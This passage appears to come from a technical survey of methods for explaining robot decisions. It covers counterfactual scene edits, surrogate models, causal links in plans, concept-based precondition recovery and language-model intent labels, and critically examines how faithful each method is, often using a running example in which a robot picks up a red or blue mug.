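A third network, the discriminator, provides the realism term by learning to tell edited images from real ones. In one example, the generator added a green cube in the gap. When the researchers put a real cube there and reran the controller, the hand reached its target. They report that the controller also succeeded with several other edits, but give no success rate.

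The realism term can prevent an exact answer by excluding a scene that somebody could easily build but that the training data did not include. In a second experiment, a simulated wheeled robot drove around an oil platform, and the generator had to edit an overhead view so that the controller would predict a different path. A barrier on only one side of the passage would have suited the requested path, but none of the demonstrations contained one. The generator replaced the single barrier with two that had a space between them, and the predicted path came closer to the requested one without matching it.

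### Rewording the request

Sometimes a robot takes the wrong object because of how someone described it. *Why Are You Wrong?* (Preintner, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that select which of two 3D shapes fits a description. A robot asked to fetch "the cup with the wide handle" faces the same task, though the study didn't involve a robot. When a model selects the wrong shape, the method keeps the shapes fixed and looks for a similar description that would have made the model select the right one.

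The search is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates. It starts with 20 versions of the description, each with one noun, verb, adjective or adverb replaced, and runs for 30 generations. Each candidate's score is the sum of two terms. The first rises with the probability of the correct shape until the model selects that shape, and includes a penalty if the model doesn't select it. The second measures how similar the new description is to the original. Any description that makes the model select the correct shape therefore ranks above all those that don't, and the one most similar to the original ranks highest. To keep the sentences natural, the best version of the method takes its replacement words from a small language model that is given the whole sentence.

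In tests on 1,000 errors shared by three models, the method found a working description in 96.5% to 100% of cases. Random replacement did almost as well, at 94.5% to 99.1%, so it seems easy to find some change of wording that alters the choice, but finding one that a person could learn from is harder. When Preintner and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the results, it rated only 32% to 39% of the new descriptions as grammatical, even with the best source of replacement words, and 50% to 61% as dissimilar in meaning to the original or worse. When the method could use any word of the same type, one of its most frequent replacements was "thin" for "thick", which made the model select the right shape by reversing part of its description.

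The better examples show how a model interprets particular words. One model tended to connect "small" with width and "short" with height, so a user who wanted the lower of two mugs would do better to ask for the short one. Knowing this helps the user even if the distinction is odd. The "thin" for "thick" replacement mainly helps an engineer, because it shows that the model handles the word badly.

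### Adding obstacles to sensor readings

*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (Remman and Lekkas, 2025) explains the actions of a small wheeled robot that drives to a goal. The robot's policy receives 180 distance readings from a laser scanner, along with the direction and distance of the goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. Neighbouring readings usually come from the same surface, so changing them independently produces scenes that could not exist. In the paper's comparison, DiCE, a general-purpose tool for counterfactuals, changed the readings independently and returned something close to noise.

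Their method adds circles and rectangles to the scene instead. Six numbers describe each obstacle's type, position, orientation and size, and a genetic algorithm varies them. The software calculates the distance readings that the new obstacles would produce and keeps the shorter of the old and new readings in each direction, as if the obstacles were really in the room. It rejects obstacles that overlap the robot. The score depends on how close the policy's output comes to the requested range (for example, "drive backwards without turning much") and, optionally, on how little the readings change.

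The researchers then built some of these scenes with cardboard boxes. With an open path to the goal, the method proposed that an obstacle directly in front of the robot would make it reverse, and the real robot did. In another test, they tried to make the robot crash by putting a large box in front of it and using the method to find what would make it drive forward. The method proposed more obstacles in front. When they added a second box, the robot started forward but then manoeuvred around both. The counterfactual was valid for one step but did not predict what the robot would do next, which is a serious limitation for a user who wants to know about a whole task. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that this applies to counterfactuals for sequential decisions in general.

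In both tests, the search gave no weight to similarity with the original scene, so the proposed obstacles would produce the requested action but were not the smallest change that would do so. The searches took 206 and 40 seconds, so a user would have to wait for an answer.

A third test, with simulated readings, is closest to the question about the mugs. The robot tended to pass obstacles on the left, and the researchers asked what would make it turn right. All 100 counterfactuals placed an obstacle on the left, so the explanation was that the robot would have turned right if something had been in the way there. This describes the policy's behaviour well but does not explain why the robot prefers the left when both sides are free.

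### When a simpler model replaces the policy

It is often easier to search a simple model that imitates the policy than the policy itself. The simple model, called a surrogate, never matches the policy exactly. Suppose a policy takes the red mug as long as the box is at least 6 centimetres away from it, and the box is now 10 centimetres away:

| Threshold in the surrogate | Change it suggests | What the policy does after that change |
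|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | Move the box to 7.9 cm | Still takes the red mug, so the counterfactual is invalid |
| 4 cm | Move the box to 3.9 cm | Switches, but moving the box to 5.9 cm would have been enough |

Running the real policy on the suggested scene exposes the first error but not the second. It also does not help if the surrogate leaves out a feature, because the search then never suggests changing that feature.

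Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, use a linear model tree as the surrogate. The tree divides the states into regions by simple comparisons, such as whether a speed is above a threshold, and has a linear formula for the action in each region. To find a counterfactual, the method starts with the regions closest to the current one in the tree. In each region, it looks for a state that differs little from the current state, preferably in few variables, but leads to a very different action. For a contrastive question, it looks for a state that leads to an action close to the foil instead. The researchers tested the method on a balancing pendulum and a simulated boat that docks with three thrusters.

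The original network then calculates the action for the state the tree found. Gjærum and colleagues argue that this makes the explanation "necessarily true", which is correct in the sense that the network really would take that action in that state. But if the tree is inaccurate there, the action may not be the one the user asked about. They also acknowledge that better counterfactuals may exist. The search order makes missing them more likely, because two almost identical states can be far apart in the tree if its first comparison separates them.

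The search took 0.21 seconds on average for the pendulum and 0.036 seconds for the boat, fast enough to use while a robot is working. It sometimes returned impossible states. The free end of the pendulum always lies on a circle, so changing only its horizontal position usually moves it off the circle. Describing the pendulum by its angle solved this, but Gjærum and colleagues expect a similar solution to be much harder to find for the boat.

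The PR2 experiment also used a surrogate. Its controller relied on classical image processing, which does not supply the gradients needed to train the generator, so Smith and Ramamoorthy trained a neural network to predict how far the hand would get. Running the edited scenes on the original controller was therefore essential, because without that check an explanation may apply only to the surrogate. *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems* (2026) applies GNNExplainer to a GNN that imitates a solver with a very small error, and measures the explanation's accuracy against the GNN's own predictions. The GNN and the solver give nearly the same answers on the test problems, but they could still depend on different inputs. For example, if every red mug in the test scenes is also free, a surrogate that uses only colour will perfectly imitate a policy that uses only whether a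 mug is free.

For small problems, a program can query the policy directly instead of using a surrogate. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from the current state and tries changing one variable by one step, then tries combinations of two such steps, and so on. The search continues through all connected states where the action stays the same and stops at states where it changes. It returns both the changes that don't affect the action and the smallest changes that do. For the colour-and-box network above, it would show that no single change switches the choice, then find the pairs of changes that do.

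The tests used grid worlds instead of robots. When a simulated taxi had reached its passenger, the trained policy's "pick up" action stayed the same in only three states, which differed only in the destination. The policy should ignore the destination at this point, because it doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. When the taxi was driving south towards a passenger, the action stayed the same in 125 states. The method needs more queries as the number of such states grows, and its variables must have a limited number of values, so it cannot search the pixels of a camera image.

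### Newer work on robot arms

Policies like the one by Lin and colleagues are still in use. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) uses a GNN that selects an action and its objects as a baseline for its robot planner. Explaining them seems to have attracted less interest, since *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only two works under graph-structured networks. Policies that work directly from camera images have no named features to rank unless someone trains classifiers to detect concepts in their activations.

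Some newer work on manipulation uses "counterfactual" for a different question. *WhatIf* (2026) predicts what would happen if a robot arm took each of several possible actions. These predictions could help to show that the foil would have had a worse outcome, but they do not identify a change in the scene that would have made the robot choose it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) comes closer, because it removes an object from the camera image and runs the model again.

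For robot arms, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, test changes that should make no difference. They take recorded demonstrations and alter the lighting, the colours of the table and background, the surface under the objects, or the irrelevant objects nearby. The task stays the same, so the robot's movements should too. For each altered scene, they calculate the "action drift":

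drift = average over time of ‖action in the altered scene − action in the original scene‖

The method first rescales the actions so that no single joint or direction dominates. It runs the policy itself, so no surrogate model introduces error.

The two policies tested, both in simulation, were very sensitive to such changes. In one task, two arms pass a cube from one to the other, and success fell from 96% to an average of 30% over 22 altered conditions. In the other, an arm stacks one cube on another, and success fell from 90% to 32%. Irrelevant objects near the target reduced stacking success to zero. Conditions with more drift tended to have more failures, with rank correlations of 0.88 for passing and 0.95 for stacking.

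D'urso and colleagues use the drift to choose extra training examples, not to explain individual actions. With 20 examples chosen to cover different kinds of drift, success at passing the cube rose to 96% across the altered conditions, compared with 56% for 20 random examples, averaged over three training runs. The researchers do not claim statistical significance.

The same measurements could still show that a plausible explanation is incomplete. If the arm moves differently when a cloth lies under the cube, then "it went there because that is where the cube is" leaves out something that influenced the movement. But drift measures movement, not the choice of object. An arm that takes a different but valid path to the right cube could have as large a drift as one that reaches for the wrong cube, so explaining the choice would also require a record of which cube the arm went for.

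## Deriving symbolic reasons from planner records and learned concepts

A task planner works with named facts and actions, and lists each action's preconditions and effects, so software can often find the reason for an action in the plan itself, without changing the scene to see what the robot does. A learned policy has no such list, but a program can try to recover some preconditions and effects by experiment and express them in words the user chooses.

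### What an action is for

In the plan for the blue mug, the robot lifts the box, puts it aside, picks up the mug and places it in the sink. Someone who sees only the second step may wonder why a robot that is supposed to fetch a mug is putting down a box. The answer is that place(box, side) empties the gripper, and pick(blue, table) requires an empty gripper. This is one of the causal links described in the first section. A program can find such links as follows:

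1. List the effects of the action in question.
2. For each effect, look for a later action that requires it, or check whether the goal does. No action in between may change the fact.
3. Repeat from the later action until the chain reaches the goal.

For the blue mug, this gives:

```
action               effect                       what requires it
pick(box, table)     holding(box) is true         place(box, side)
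                     blocks(box, blue) is false   pick(blue, table)
place(box, side)     handempty is true            pick(blue, table)
pick(blue, table)    holding(blue) is true        place(blue, sink)
place(blue, sink)    on(blue, sink) is true       the goal
```

An explanation that gives only one link can mislead. If the robot has already put the red mug in the sink, "I moved the box so that I could pick up the blue mug" may be true, but picking up the blue mug contributes nothing to the goal. An action can also be unnecessary even when a chain of links connects it to the goal. Such a chain connected Tom's detour via shelf 4 in the warehouse to the goal, although the plan would have worked without the detour.

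The chain also can't explain the choice between the mugs, because picking up either one allows the robot to put it in the sink. It explains why the robot picks up a mug at all, but a user who wants to know why it picked the red one still needs the comparison of costs.

Some planners work backwards from the goal and add an action because a later one needs its effect, so each link in the chain is the planner's own reason for adding an action. A planner that builds sequences forward from the initial state never adds pick(box, table) in order to free the mug. In that case, the link explains why the finished sequence works, which is usually what the user wants to know, but an engineer debugging the search needs a record of the search.

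### Naming a node higher in the behaviour tree

Early methods for explaining behaviour trees answer "why are you doing this?" with the name of an ancestor, meaning a node above the current one on the same branch. Suppose the designer of the mug-fetching tree labelled its nodes like this:

```
put a mug in the sink                  fallback
    put the red mug in the sink        sequence
        is the red mug free?           condition
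        pick up the red mug            action
        place the red mug              action
    put the blue mug in the sink       sequence
        ...
```

If a user asks why the robot is picking up the red mug, the software goes up one level and answers "to put the red mug in the sink". If the user asks again, it answers "to put a mug in the sink". This takes almost no computation and needs no causal model.

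The answer is partly faithful, because the action did run as part of that branch. But the stated purpose comes from a label, which doesn't affect what the robot does. If someone renamed the red branch "clear the table", the robot would behave the same way but give a different explanation. By contrast, removing a precondition from a planner's model can change the plan. Answers from labels are only as accurate as the designer's descriptions, and they go out of date if someone edits a branch without renaming it.

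They also leave out why the robot is on a particular branch. If a box blocks the red mug and the robot turns to the blue one, the ancestor answer is "to put the blue mug in the sink". The robot switched because the condition on the red branch failed, but that condition is not above the current action in the tree. The causal search by Love and colleagues can find the failed condition.

### From relations between objects to a sentence

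Engineers write the facts in a planner's model and the labels in a behaviour tree by hand. *Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (Ziaeetabar, 2026) instead presents a system that derives its symbols from video of a person handling objects. The system infers which step is under way and predicts the next one.

An enriched semantic event chain is a table with one row for each ordered pair of objects (hands count as objects) and one column for each moment when a relation between two of them changes. Each cell contains three relations:

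- contact: touching or not touching
- position: inside, on, above, below or around
- movement: for example, getting close, moving apart, moving together or stable

Vision models detect objects, and fixed geometric rules turn their outlines and paths into relations. For instance, a spoon is "inside" a cup if enough of the spoon's outline lies within the cup's. Each relation has a confidence between 0 and 1.

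The possible steps, such as approach, grasp, lift and pour, come from a small library with hand-written preconditions. The system scores each step u by how well the current relations meet its preconditions:

σ(u) = (sum of the confidences of the preconditions that hold) / (number of preconditions)

The system selects the step with the highest σ(u) + γψ(u) among those whose score exceeds a threshold. Here ψ is an optional prior, such as how common the step is, and γ sets its weight. To build an explanation, the system collects the events that helped meet the selected step's preconditions and drops those with low "saliency", a measure of how strongly they supported the step. It inserts the remaining relations into a sentence template. For a grasp, the template produces a sentence to the effect that the hand approached and touched the object, with references to the relevant events.

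Ziaeetabar argues that these explanations remain faithful because they come directly from the symbolic state, with no separate learned explainer. This does rule out one problem from the first section, where a second network produced a plausible sentence about the box. But an explanation can consist entirely of facts from the right state and still omit what decided the matter. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and two steps score as follows:

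```
         confidence of each precondition     σ        prior     total
grasp    0.9   0.9   0.9   does not hold     0.675    0.10      0.775
lift     0.7   0.7   0.7   0.7               0.700    0         0.700
```

The system selects "grasp". Its explanation can include the three relations that supported grasping, but not the precondition that failed, because only events that helped to meet the preconditions qualify. It also can't include the prior, without which the system would have selected "lift", or the optional look-ahead, which simulates a few further steps when scores are close. The paper gives no formula for saliency, so readers can't tell which relations an explanation would drop. The system could fix most of these problems by logging the scores and priors of the two best steps.

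The tests used videos of people working in kitchens or assembling objects, and no robot used the system to choose an action. The system recognized the current action in 42.5% of the kitchen cases and 43.0% of the assembly cases, so more than half of the explanations for current actions would have justified a wrong answer. When Ziaeetabar replaced the reasoning about preconditions with a direct mapping from relations to actions, accuracy on the kitchen videos fell to 37.5%. This shows that the preconditions influence the output overall, but not that the relations in any one explanation did. The evidence on the explanations themselves consists of examples, such as one of a person cutting a cucumber.

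### Describing how two plans differ

*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) begins with a robot that already has two plans for responding to a person who asks for a drink. It could bring tea from the microwave or cola from the fridge. The software stores both plans in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations from which a program can draw conclusions.

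| Plan | Tasks | Cost | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring tea | 6 | 27 | 27 s |
| Bring cola | 8 | 59 | 59 s |

Rules compare the plans on each quality, and a lower value is always better. One plan counts as better overall only if it is better on every quality, as the tea plan is here. The red plan for the mugs also meets this criterion if every action takes equally long. If one plan has a lower cost but takes longer, neither counts as better overall. Under the rule as written, the same is true if the plans tie on even one quality. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues offer this criterion as an example that users can replace, perhaps with weights. Weights would need some care because cost and duration are the same number in the drinks example, so weighting both would count one advantage twice.

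An algorithm called ACXON then turns the stored facts into text:

1. It collects facts about the two plans at one of three levels of detail. Level 1 has only direct comparisons, such as which plan is cheaper. Level 2 adds each plan's tasks and qualities. Level 3 adds further facts about these, such as the actual costs and the order of the tasks.
2. It removes facts that are the same for both plans.
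3. It groups the remaining facts by relation, puts them in order, and joins them with words such as "while" and "which".

The text for the drinks begins "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'". It then lists "T5-give object" as a task of the tea plan and "T7-give object" as a task of the cola plan. The robot hands over the drink in both plans, but the algorithm counts these tasks as different because their names contain different step numbers.

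The gap is bigger for the mugs, because the stored facts include the order of the tasks but not the reasons for it. The text would list moving the box as a task in the blue plan without connecting it to the blue mug. ACXON works with any relations in the ontology, so an engineer could probably fix this by storing the causal links as facts.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 pairs of plans from planning competitions. The baseline was an earlier algorithm that describes each plan separately. They estimated how long the text would take to read aloud, at 160 words per minute:

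| Level of detail | Each plan separately | ACXON |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 9 s |
| 2 | 171 s | 101 s |
| 3 | 783 s | 259 s |

At level 3, the number of facts fell from about 306 to 91. At level 1, ACXON's text is longer because it includes the comparison, whereas the baseline only identifies both as plans. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues acknowledge that the texts at levels 2 and 3 are still far too long for a conversation. They suggest starting with level 1, or limiting the text to qualities such as cost, which reduced the drinks example from 15 facts to 7. They have not yet tested the texts with people.

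The text is faithful if the robot acts on the result of the rules, since it includes that result and the comparisons that produced it. When the rules give no result and the robot chooses in some other way, the text only lists differences, possibly none of which affected the choice.

### Storing the alternatives with the decision

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes that a robot make a record at the time of each decision. The record contains the robot's command, the alternatives it considered, its reason for preferring the command, and the conditions under which it would have switched to an alternative. In the paper's example, a mobile robot stops because a worker is 1.5 metres away and the collision risk is 0.70. It also records that it would have slowed down instead if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and would have continued if the risk had been below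 0.2.

A record for the mugs might look like this:

```
chosen           red mug, cost 2
alternative      blue mug, cost 4
reason           lower cost
would switch     if the red plan cost more than 4
```

This record contains both a contrastive and a counterfactual answer. It remains usable after someone updates the planner or moves the box, when rerunning the same problem might give a different result.

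The proposal has been tested only in a simulated warehouse, on 500 decisions by a mobile robot that did not handle objects. The simulation dropped some data to imitate faults. Temel then counted the decisions an investigator could reconstruct, meaning those whose logs contained an action, its alternatives and a reason. This did not test whether the switching conditions were true, so a record containing "would take the blue mug if the lamp were on" would score as well as the one above.

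The numbers are also inconsistent. Temel reports that 98.1% of the decisions could be reconstructed but also that 23 of the 500 could not, which would be 95.4%. The lower figure is close to what the simulated faults alone would produce, since they cut off the reason in 2% of cases and prevented the switching conditions from being generated in 2.5%. The result therefore mostly reflects how often the simulation was set to fail. Temel estimated the competing methods' scores from their design and did not run them.

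A proper test would change the distance or the cost, run the decision again and see whether the robot switches. It would also expose ambiguities, such as whether the condition assumes the collision risk stays at 0.70. The record doesn't specify this, and moving the worker back to 2 metres would presumably lower the risk too. Software can copy the conditions from the rule if fixed thresholds determine the action, but if a neural network does, someone has to find them with a search like those in the previous section.

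### Recovering preconditions from a black box

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) produce symbolic reasons for systems that have no readable model. Their method needs only a simulator in which a program can try actions and observe the results. The user proposes an alternative plan, and the program runs it. If an action fails, the program looks for a missing precondition. If the plan works but has a higher cost than the system's own, the program looks for the circumstances that raise the cost. If the plan works at the same or lower cost, the system can adopt it.

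The explanations use concepts that users supply. In one test, graduate students played two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and suggested 25 concepts for one version and 38 for the other. For each concept they kept, the researchers then used examples to train a classifier, a small model that detects whether the concept is true in a given state.

A precondition must be true in every state where the action works, so the program finds a missing precondition by elimination. It starts with all the concepts that were absent when the action failed. It then samples other states by taking random steps from states in the two plans. Whenever the action works in a sampled state, the program rules out any concept that is absent there.

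Suppose a user asks why the robot didn't simply pick up the blue mug, and the concepts are "clear" (nothing is in front of the blue mug), "lamp on", "drawer open" and "gripper empty":

```
                 clear    lamp on    drawer open    gripper empty    pick works
failed attempt   no       no         no             yes              no
sample 1         yes      yes        no             yes              yes
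sample 2         no       yes        yes            yes              no
sample 3         yes      no         yes            yes              yes
```

The program starts with "clear", "lamp on" and "drawer open". It leaves out the precondition "gripper empty" because it was true during the failed attempt and so can't explain the failure. Sample 1 eliminates "drawer open", and sample 3 eliminates "lamp on". Sample 2 eliminates nothing because the pick failed. This leaves "clear", so the explanation is that the robot could not pick up the mug because something was in front of it.

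It could be a coincidence that "clear" was true in both of the states where the pick worked. The program therefore calculates a confidence. Let q be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and p the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. If the concept is a precondition, it is certain to be true wherever the action works. Otherwise, it is true there with probability p. Each working state in which the concept is true therefore changes q to

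q / (q + p × (1 − q))

If q starts at 0.5 and "clear" is true in 20% of all states, sample 1 raises q to 0.83 and sample 3 raises it to 0.96. If "clear" were true in 90% of all states, the two samples would raise q to only 0.55, because a concept that common would probably have been true in those two states anyway. The same effect appeared in tests on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the method found the right precondition for all four failed plans, but its confidence was only just above 0.5 for three of them.

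To explain an action's cost, the program looks for statements of the form "this action costs at least k when this concept is true", using as few concepts as it can. In one version of Sokoban, it found that pushing a box from a pink cell costs at least 10, compared with the usual 1. Because k is the lowest cost among the sampled states, the statement is false if the action costs less in an unsampled state where the concept is true.

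The method found the expected explanation in every test, and most participants in a user study preferred its explanations to simpler ones. But all the tests used games. For a robot arm, the simulator would have to model grasps accurately, and what the user considers a single step, such as "pick up the mug", would consist of many small movements. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest treating those movements as one action.

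*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), a review of explanations that use concepts, presents the recovered model as an approximation of the agent. However, the samples show which actions work and their costs, not how the agent chooses between them. If a policy takes the red mug because of its colour, the method will still find that something is in front of the blue mug, which is true but isn't the policy's reason. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly with its own model, and warn that if it doesn't, the explanations could lead people to trust it too much.

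### When a concept is missing, misread or never on its own

If nobody had thought of "clear", the program would start with "lamp on" and "drawer open" and eliminate both. An empty list means that its vocabulary can't explain the failure, so the program can ask the user for more concepts, perhaps after highlighting the part of the image that seems to matter.

The list can also become empty when the vocabulary lacks a needed combination of its concepts. If the robot can pick up the mug whenever it is clear in front or open from above, neither concept is true in every state where the pickup works. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add combined concepts, such as "clear in front or open from above". The program can generate these itself, but they make the list longer.

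A missing concept does more harm when a correlated concept takes its place. Suppose the user never mentioned "clear" but did mention "box on the side table". If the robot moved the box there in every sample where it freed the mug, this concept would be true whenever the pick worked. The program would then explain that the pick failed because the box was not on the side table, and its confidence in that explanation would rise with each sample. A user who believed it might clear a space on the side table when putting the box on the floor would have been enough.

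Yeh and colleagues describe a measure that can reveal some of these gaps. It was developed for classifiers and compares how well one can predict the right answer from the concepts alone with how well the full model does:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

If the pick works in half of the sampled states, guessing is right 50% of the time. If the best prediction from "lamp on" and "drawer open" is right 60% of the time, and the simulator is always right, completeness is only 0.2. In one of their examples, the output depends on whether an odd number of features are present. Completeness is 1 when all the features are included as concepts, but removing any single one lowers it to 0. The measure would not reveal the problem with the side table, because that concept predicts success perfectly in the samples.

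A single classifier error can eliminate the right answer if the program rules out a concept as soon as it seems to be absent from a working state. Sreedharan and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge, where the classifiers had an average accuracy of 99.72%, which still means one or two mistakes in 500 states. They therefore included the classifiers' error rates in the confidence calculation and dropped a concept only when its probability fell below 0.01.

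For example, suppose the classifier for "clear" is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. Samples 1 and 3 then raise the confidence to 0.94 instead of 0.96. If the classifier misses "clear" in the next working state, the confidence falls to 0.53, and one more correct reading raises it to 0.82. Strict elimination would have permanently ruled out the concept after the miss.

This doesn't protect against a classifier error in the state where the original failure occurred. The program starts only with concepts that seem to be absent from that state, so if the classifier wrongly detects "clear" there, no number of samples can add it to the list. The program could guard against this by asking the user to confirm the concepts it detected in that state.

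Finally, suppose the vocabulary contains both "clear" and "box on the side table", and the two are always true together. No sample rules out either one. In the general confidence calculation, p is the probability of a concept given the others. Here p is 1, so q stays at 0.5 for both concepts, which is correct because the samples can't distinguish between them. In the experiments, however, Sreedharan and colleagues simplified the calculation by assuming that concepts are independent. With that assumption and the earlier numbers, both concepts would reach 0.96, and the program could return either one. That does no harm if the two are different words for one condition, but it does if a user might change one without the other. Many of the concepts that their participants suggested were correlated, and some described the same thing.

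Yeh and colleagues give a similar example with photographs. A model responds only to whether an animal is black or white, but 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black, so the concept "cat" also appears to influence it. To solve this, they describe intervening on one concept and measuring the average change in the output. With photographs, this may require a second model to generate the altered images. With a simulator, a program can put the box on the floor and try the pick. If the pick succeeds, "box on the side table" was not a precondition. Random steps may never produce that scene, so someone may have to set it up deliberately.

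## Generating statements of intent with language models

The methods in the previous section depend on words supplied in advance, such as node labels, sentence templates or trained concepts. A language model doesn't need them and can produce a fluent sentence about almost any scene. Researchers have begun to use language models to generate intent descriptions, which state the intended outcome of an action, such as "the robot is picking up the red mug to put it in the sink". How much such a sentence reveals about the robot depends on what information the model received and whether the robot had already chosen its action.

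### Sentences about a finished plan

Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues (2025), in *CoRI*, present a system that announces a robot's next movements to the person it is assisting. The system receives a camera image that includes the person, and a planned motion in the form of a list of waypoints. Each waypoint gives a time, the gripper's position, whether the gripper is open, its speed and the force it should apply. The system receives no description of the task. It works as follows:

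1. Software finds the person in the image, blurs the face and marks points such as the wrist and elbow.
2. It cuts the motion into segments wherever the gripper opens or closes, a contact force starts or stops, or the arm pauses for more than two seconds.
3. It draws each segment on the image, using colour to show speed and force.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, answers simple questions about each segment and describes it. After the last segment, it infers the purpose of the whole motion and anything the person needs to do.
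5. A second model, o3-mini, turns these notes into one sentence per segment, which the robot speaks just before or as it starts to move.

To put the red mug in the sink, the gripper closes once and opens once, so there are three segments: reaching, carrying and withdrawing. If someone is standing nearby, the system might produce this for the second segment:

> I'm moving the red mug to the sink, because I want to put the red mug there.

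The first half is true if the waypoints lead to the sink, but the second half is a guess and slightly wrong. The planner's goal was to have either mug in the sink, but the image shows only the red mug's path. A listener could easily conclude that somebody had asked for the red mug. The system could avoid this error by taking the goal from the planner, but Wang and colleagues left the goal out so that the system would work with any task.

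Sixteen people tested CoRI with two robots, which moved a dry washcloth or a dummy shaver along their arm, or brought them a spoonful of food. Some trials had no announcements, and others used a template that only named the nearest body part, such as "I'm moving towards your [wrist]". Participants rated CoRI higher on every question. The largest differences were on whether the robot communicated its intentions and what the participant should do, which is unsurprising because the template can express neither.

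Wang and colleagues also wrote a full description of each segment, including its purpose, and used another language model to estimate how likely it was that CoRI's sentence followed from the description. The average was 0.95 for all three tasks, close to the 0.96 to 0.98 for short summaries of the descriptions. The guesses about purpose therefore seem to have been mostly right, but the purpose is easy to guess when the object is a washcloth, a shaver or a spoon. A harder test would use one motion that could serve two purposes, such as taking away a mug to wash it or to refill it.

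### Selecting evidence from the robot's logs

A language model can also work from records of the robot's decisions instead of inferring the purpose from an image. *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (Wachowiak et al., 2026) connects a task planner to a logging system that attaches explanation material to each plan step, such as a heatmap from a vision model or feedback from the navigation software. When a user asks about the robot's past behaviour, a language model selects the relevant steps and combines their logs into one explanation, which can include text and images.

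They tested the selection on 180 questions about six plans from two domains. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of selected steps that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant steps that the model selected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the robot has carried out the blue plan and a user asks why it moved the box. The relevant steps are picking up the box, putting it aside and picking up the blue mug. If the model selects only the two steps with the box, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

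| Method of selection | F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 0.91 |
| Comparing numerical representations of meaning | 0.62 |
| Matching keywords and sentence structure | 0.02 |

The keyword matcher found almost nothing, so the 0.62 is the more useful comparison. In a preliminary study with 30 participants, users preferred the combined explanations to the raw logs and to the planner's explanations alone. Neither result shows whether the final text is accurate, because a language model can select the right steps and then add a reason that is not in the logs for those steps.

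The logs also limit which questions the system can answer. The red plan contains no step with the blue mug, so someone who asks "why not the blue mug?" can get a proper answer only if the logger saved the comparison along with the step that picks up the red mug. The explanation could then be:

> The robot picked up the red mug because the plan with the blue mug would have cost 4 instead of 2.

This sentence is true if the planner computed both costs during that run and chose the lower one. The behaviour tree would leave no costs in the log, but a language model given the layout of the table might still produce the same sentence.

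### Labels from a model that watches the robot

A learned policy has no logged goals or costs. Some researchers therefore use a large vision-language model, called a teacher, to label each movement in recorded demonstrations with its purpose. They then use these labels to train the policy.

Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Act with Intent*, divide demonstrations into segments of about 1.6 seconds. For each one, the teacher receives the instruction, the camera image at the start, a rough summary of the arm's movements and a video of the segment. The prompt asks it to reason briefly about what changes and why this advances the instruction, then to state the outcome in one sentence. A label for the mugs might be:

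> The red mug is lifted off the table, ready to be moved to the sink.

The label is true if the mug left the table and was on its way to the sink, whether the demonstrator chose the red mug because the other was blocked, because the red one was closer or because of its colour. It records how an observer, the teacher, interpreted the behaviour after being told the instruction and asked how the segment advances it. If the demonstrator had bumped the mug by accident, the teacher might well have described this as progress towards the sink.

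Zha, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *EgoLAP*, go further by generating a reason for each movement. Their data include robot demonstrations and first-person videos of people working with their hands. Software first converts about one second of motion into words, such as "move forward 2 cm, move down 4 cm, close gripper". A version of Google's Gemini then uses this description, the images, the instruction and recent movements to write a few sentences about why the movement makes sense.

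Gemini therefore receives the action before it writes the reason. The prompt also requires the reason to match the movement and never to misstate its vertical direction. Zha and colleagues found that including the action grounded the labels better in the scene. But it also means that Gemini justifies every movement, even the bad ones.

In one example, a robot is about to press the pump on a bottle, and the label includes advice to control the downward motion to avoid tipping the bottle. The advice is sensible, but a movement of 1 cm forward and 2 cm down is no evidence that the demonstrator was thinking about tipping. In another example, a person is cutting fabric, and the label's description of the movement, "repositions the active cutting zone conveniently", would fit almost any movement of the fabric.

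A label in this style for the red mug might be:

> The red mug stands clear of the box. The gripper should move forward and down to close around it.

The first sentence is true if nothing blocks the mug, and the second if the movement would put the gripper in the right place to grasp it. Neither shows that the demonstrator chose this mug because the path was clear. Gemini also had to write an "alternative-motion diagnostic" for each step, which sounds closer to a contrastive explanation, but Zha and colleagues did not use that field in training.

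### What the policy can learn from the labels

The policy in *Act with Intent* does not learn to write the teacher's sentences. As the teacher processes the video and other evidence, its network forms internal activations. Lee and colleagues average these into eight vectors and train the policy's action decoder, the part that produces movements, to form similar vectors halfway through its own computation:

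loss = average over the eight vectors of (1 − cosine similarity to the teacher's vector)

The policy must match the teacher from the current image, the instruction and the arm's position, without the video of what happens next, so it has to predict the outcome of its movement. Two further training targets represent the teacher's sentence and the camera image at the end of the segment.

There is good evidence that intent labels make the policy represent outcomes more clearly. A simple classifier using the policy's vectors identified which of four tasks a segment came from with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for a similar policy without the labels. The policy's success rate also rose from 64.3% to 84.7% on a simulated benchmark and from 62.0% to 68.7% on a real two-armed robot.

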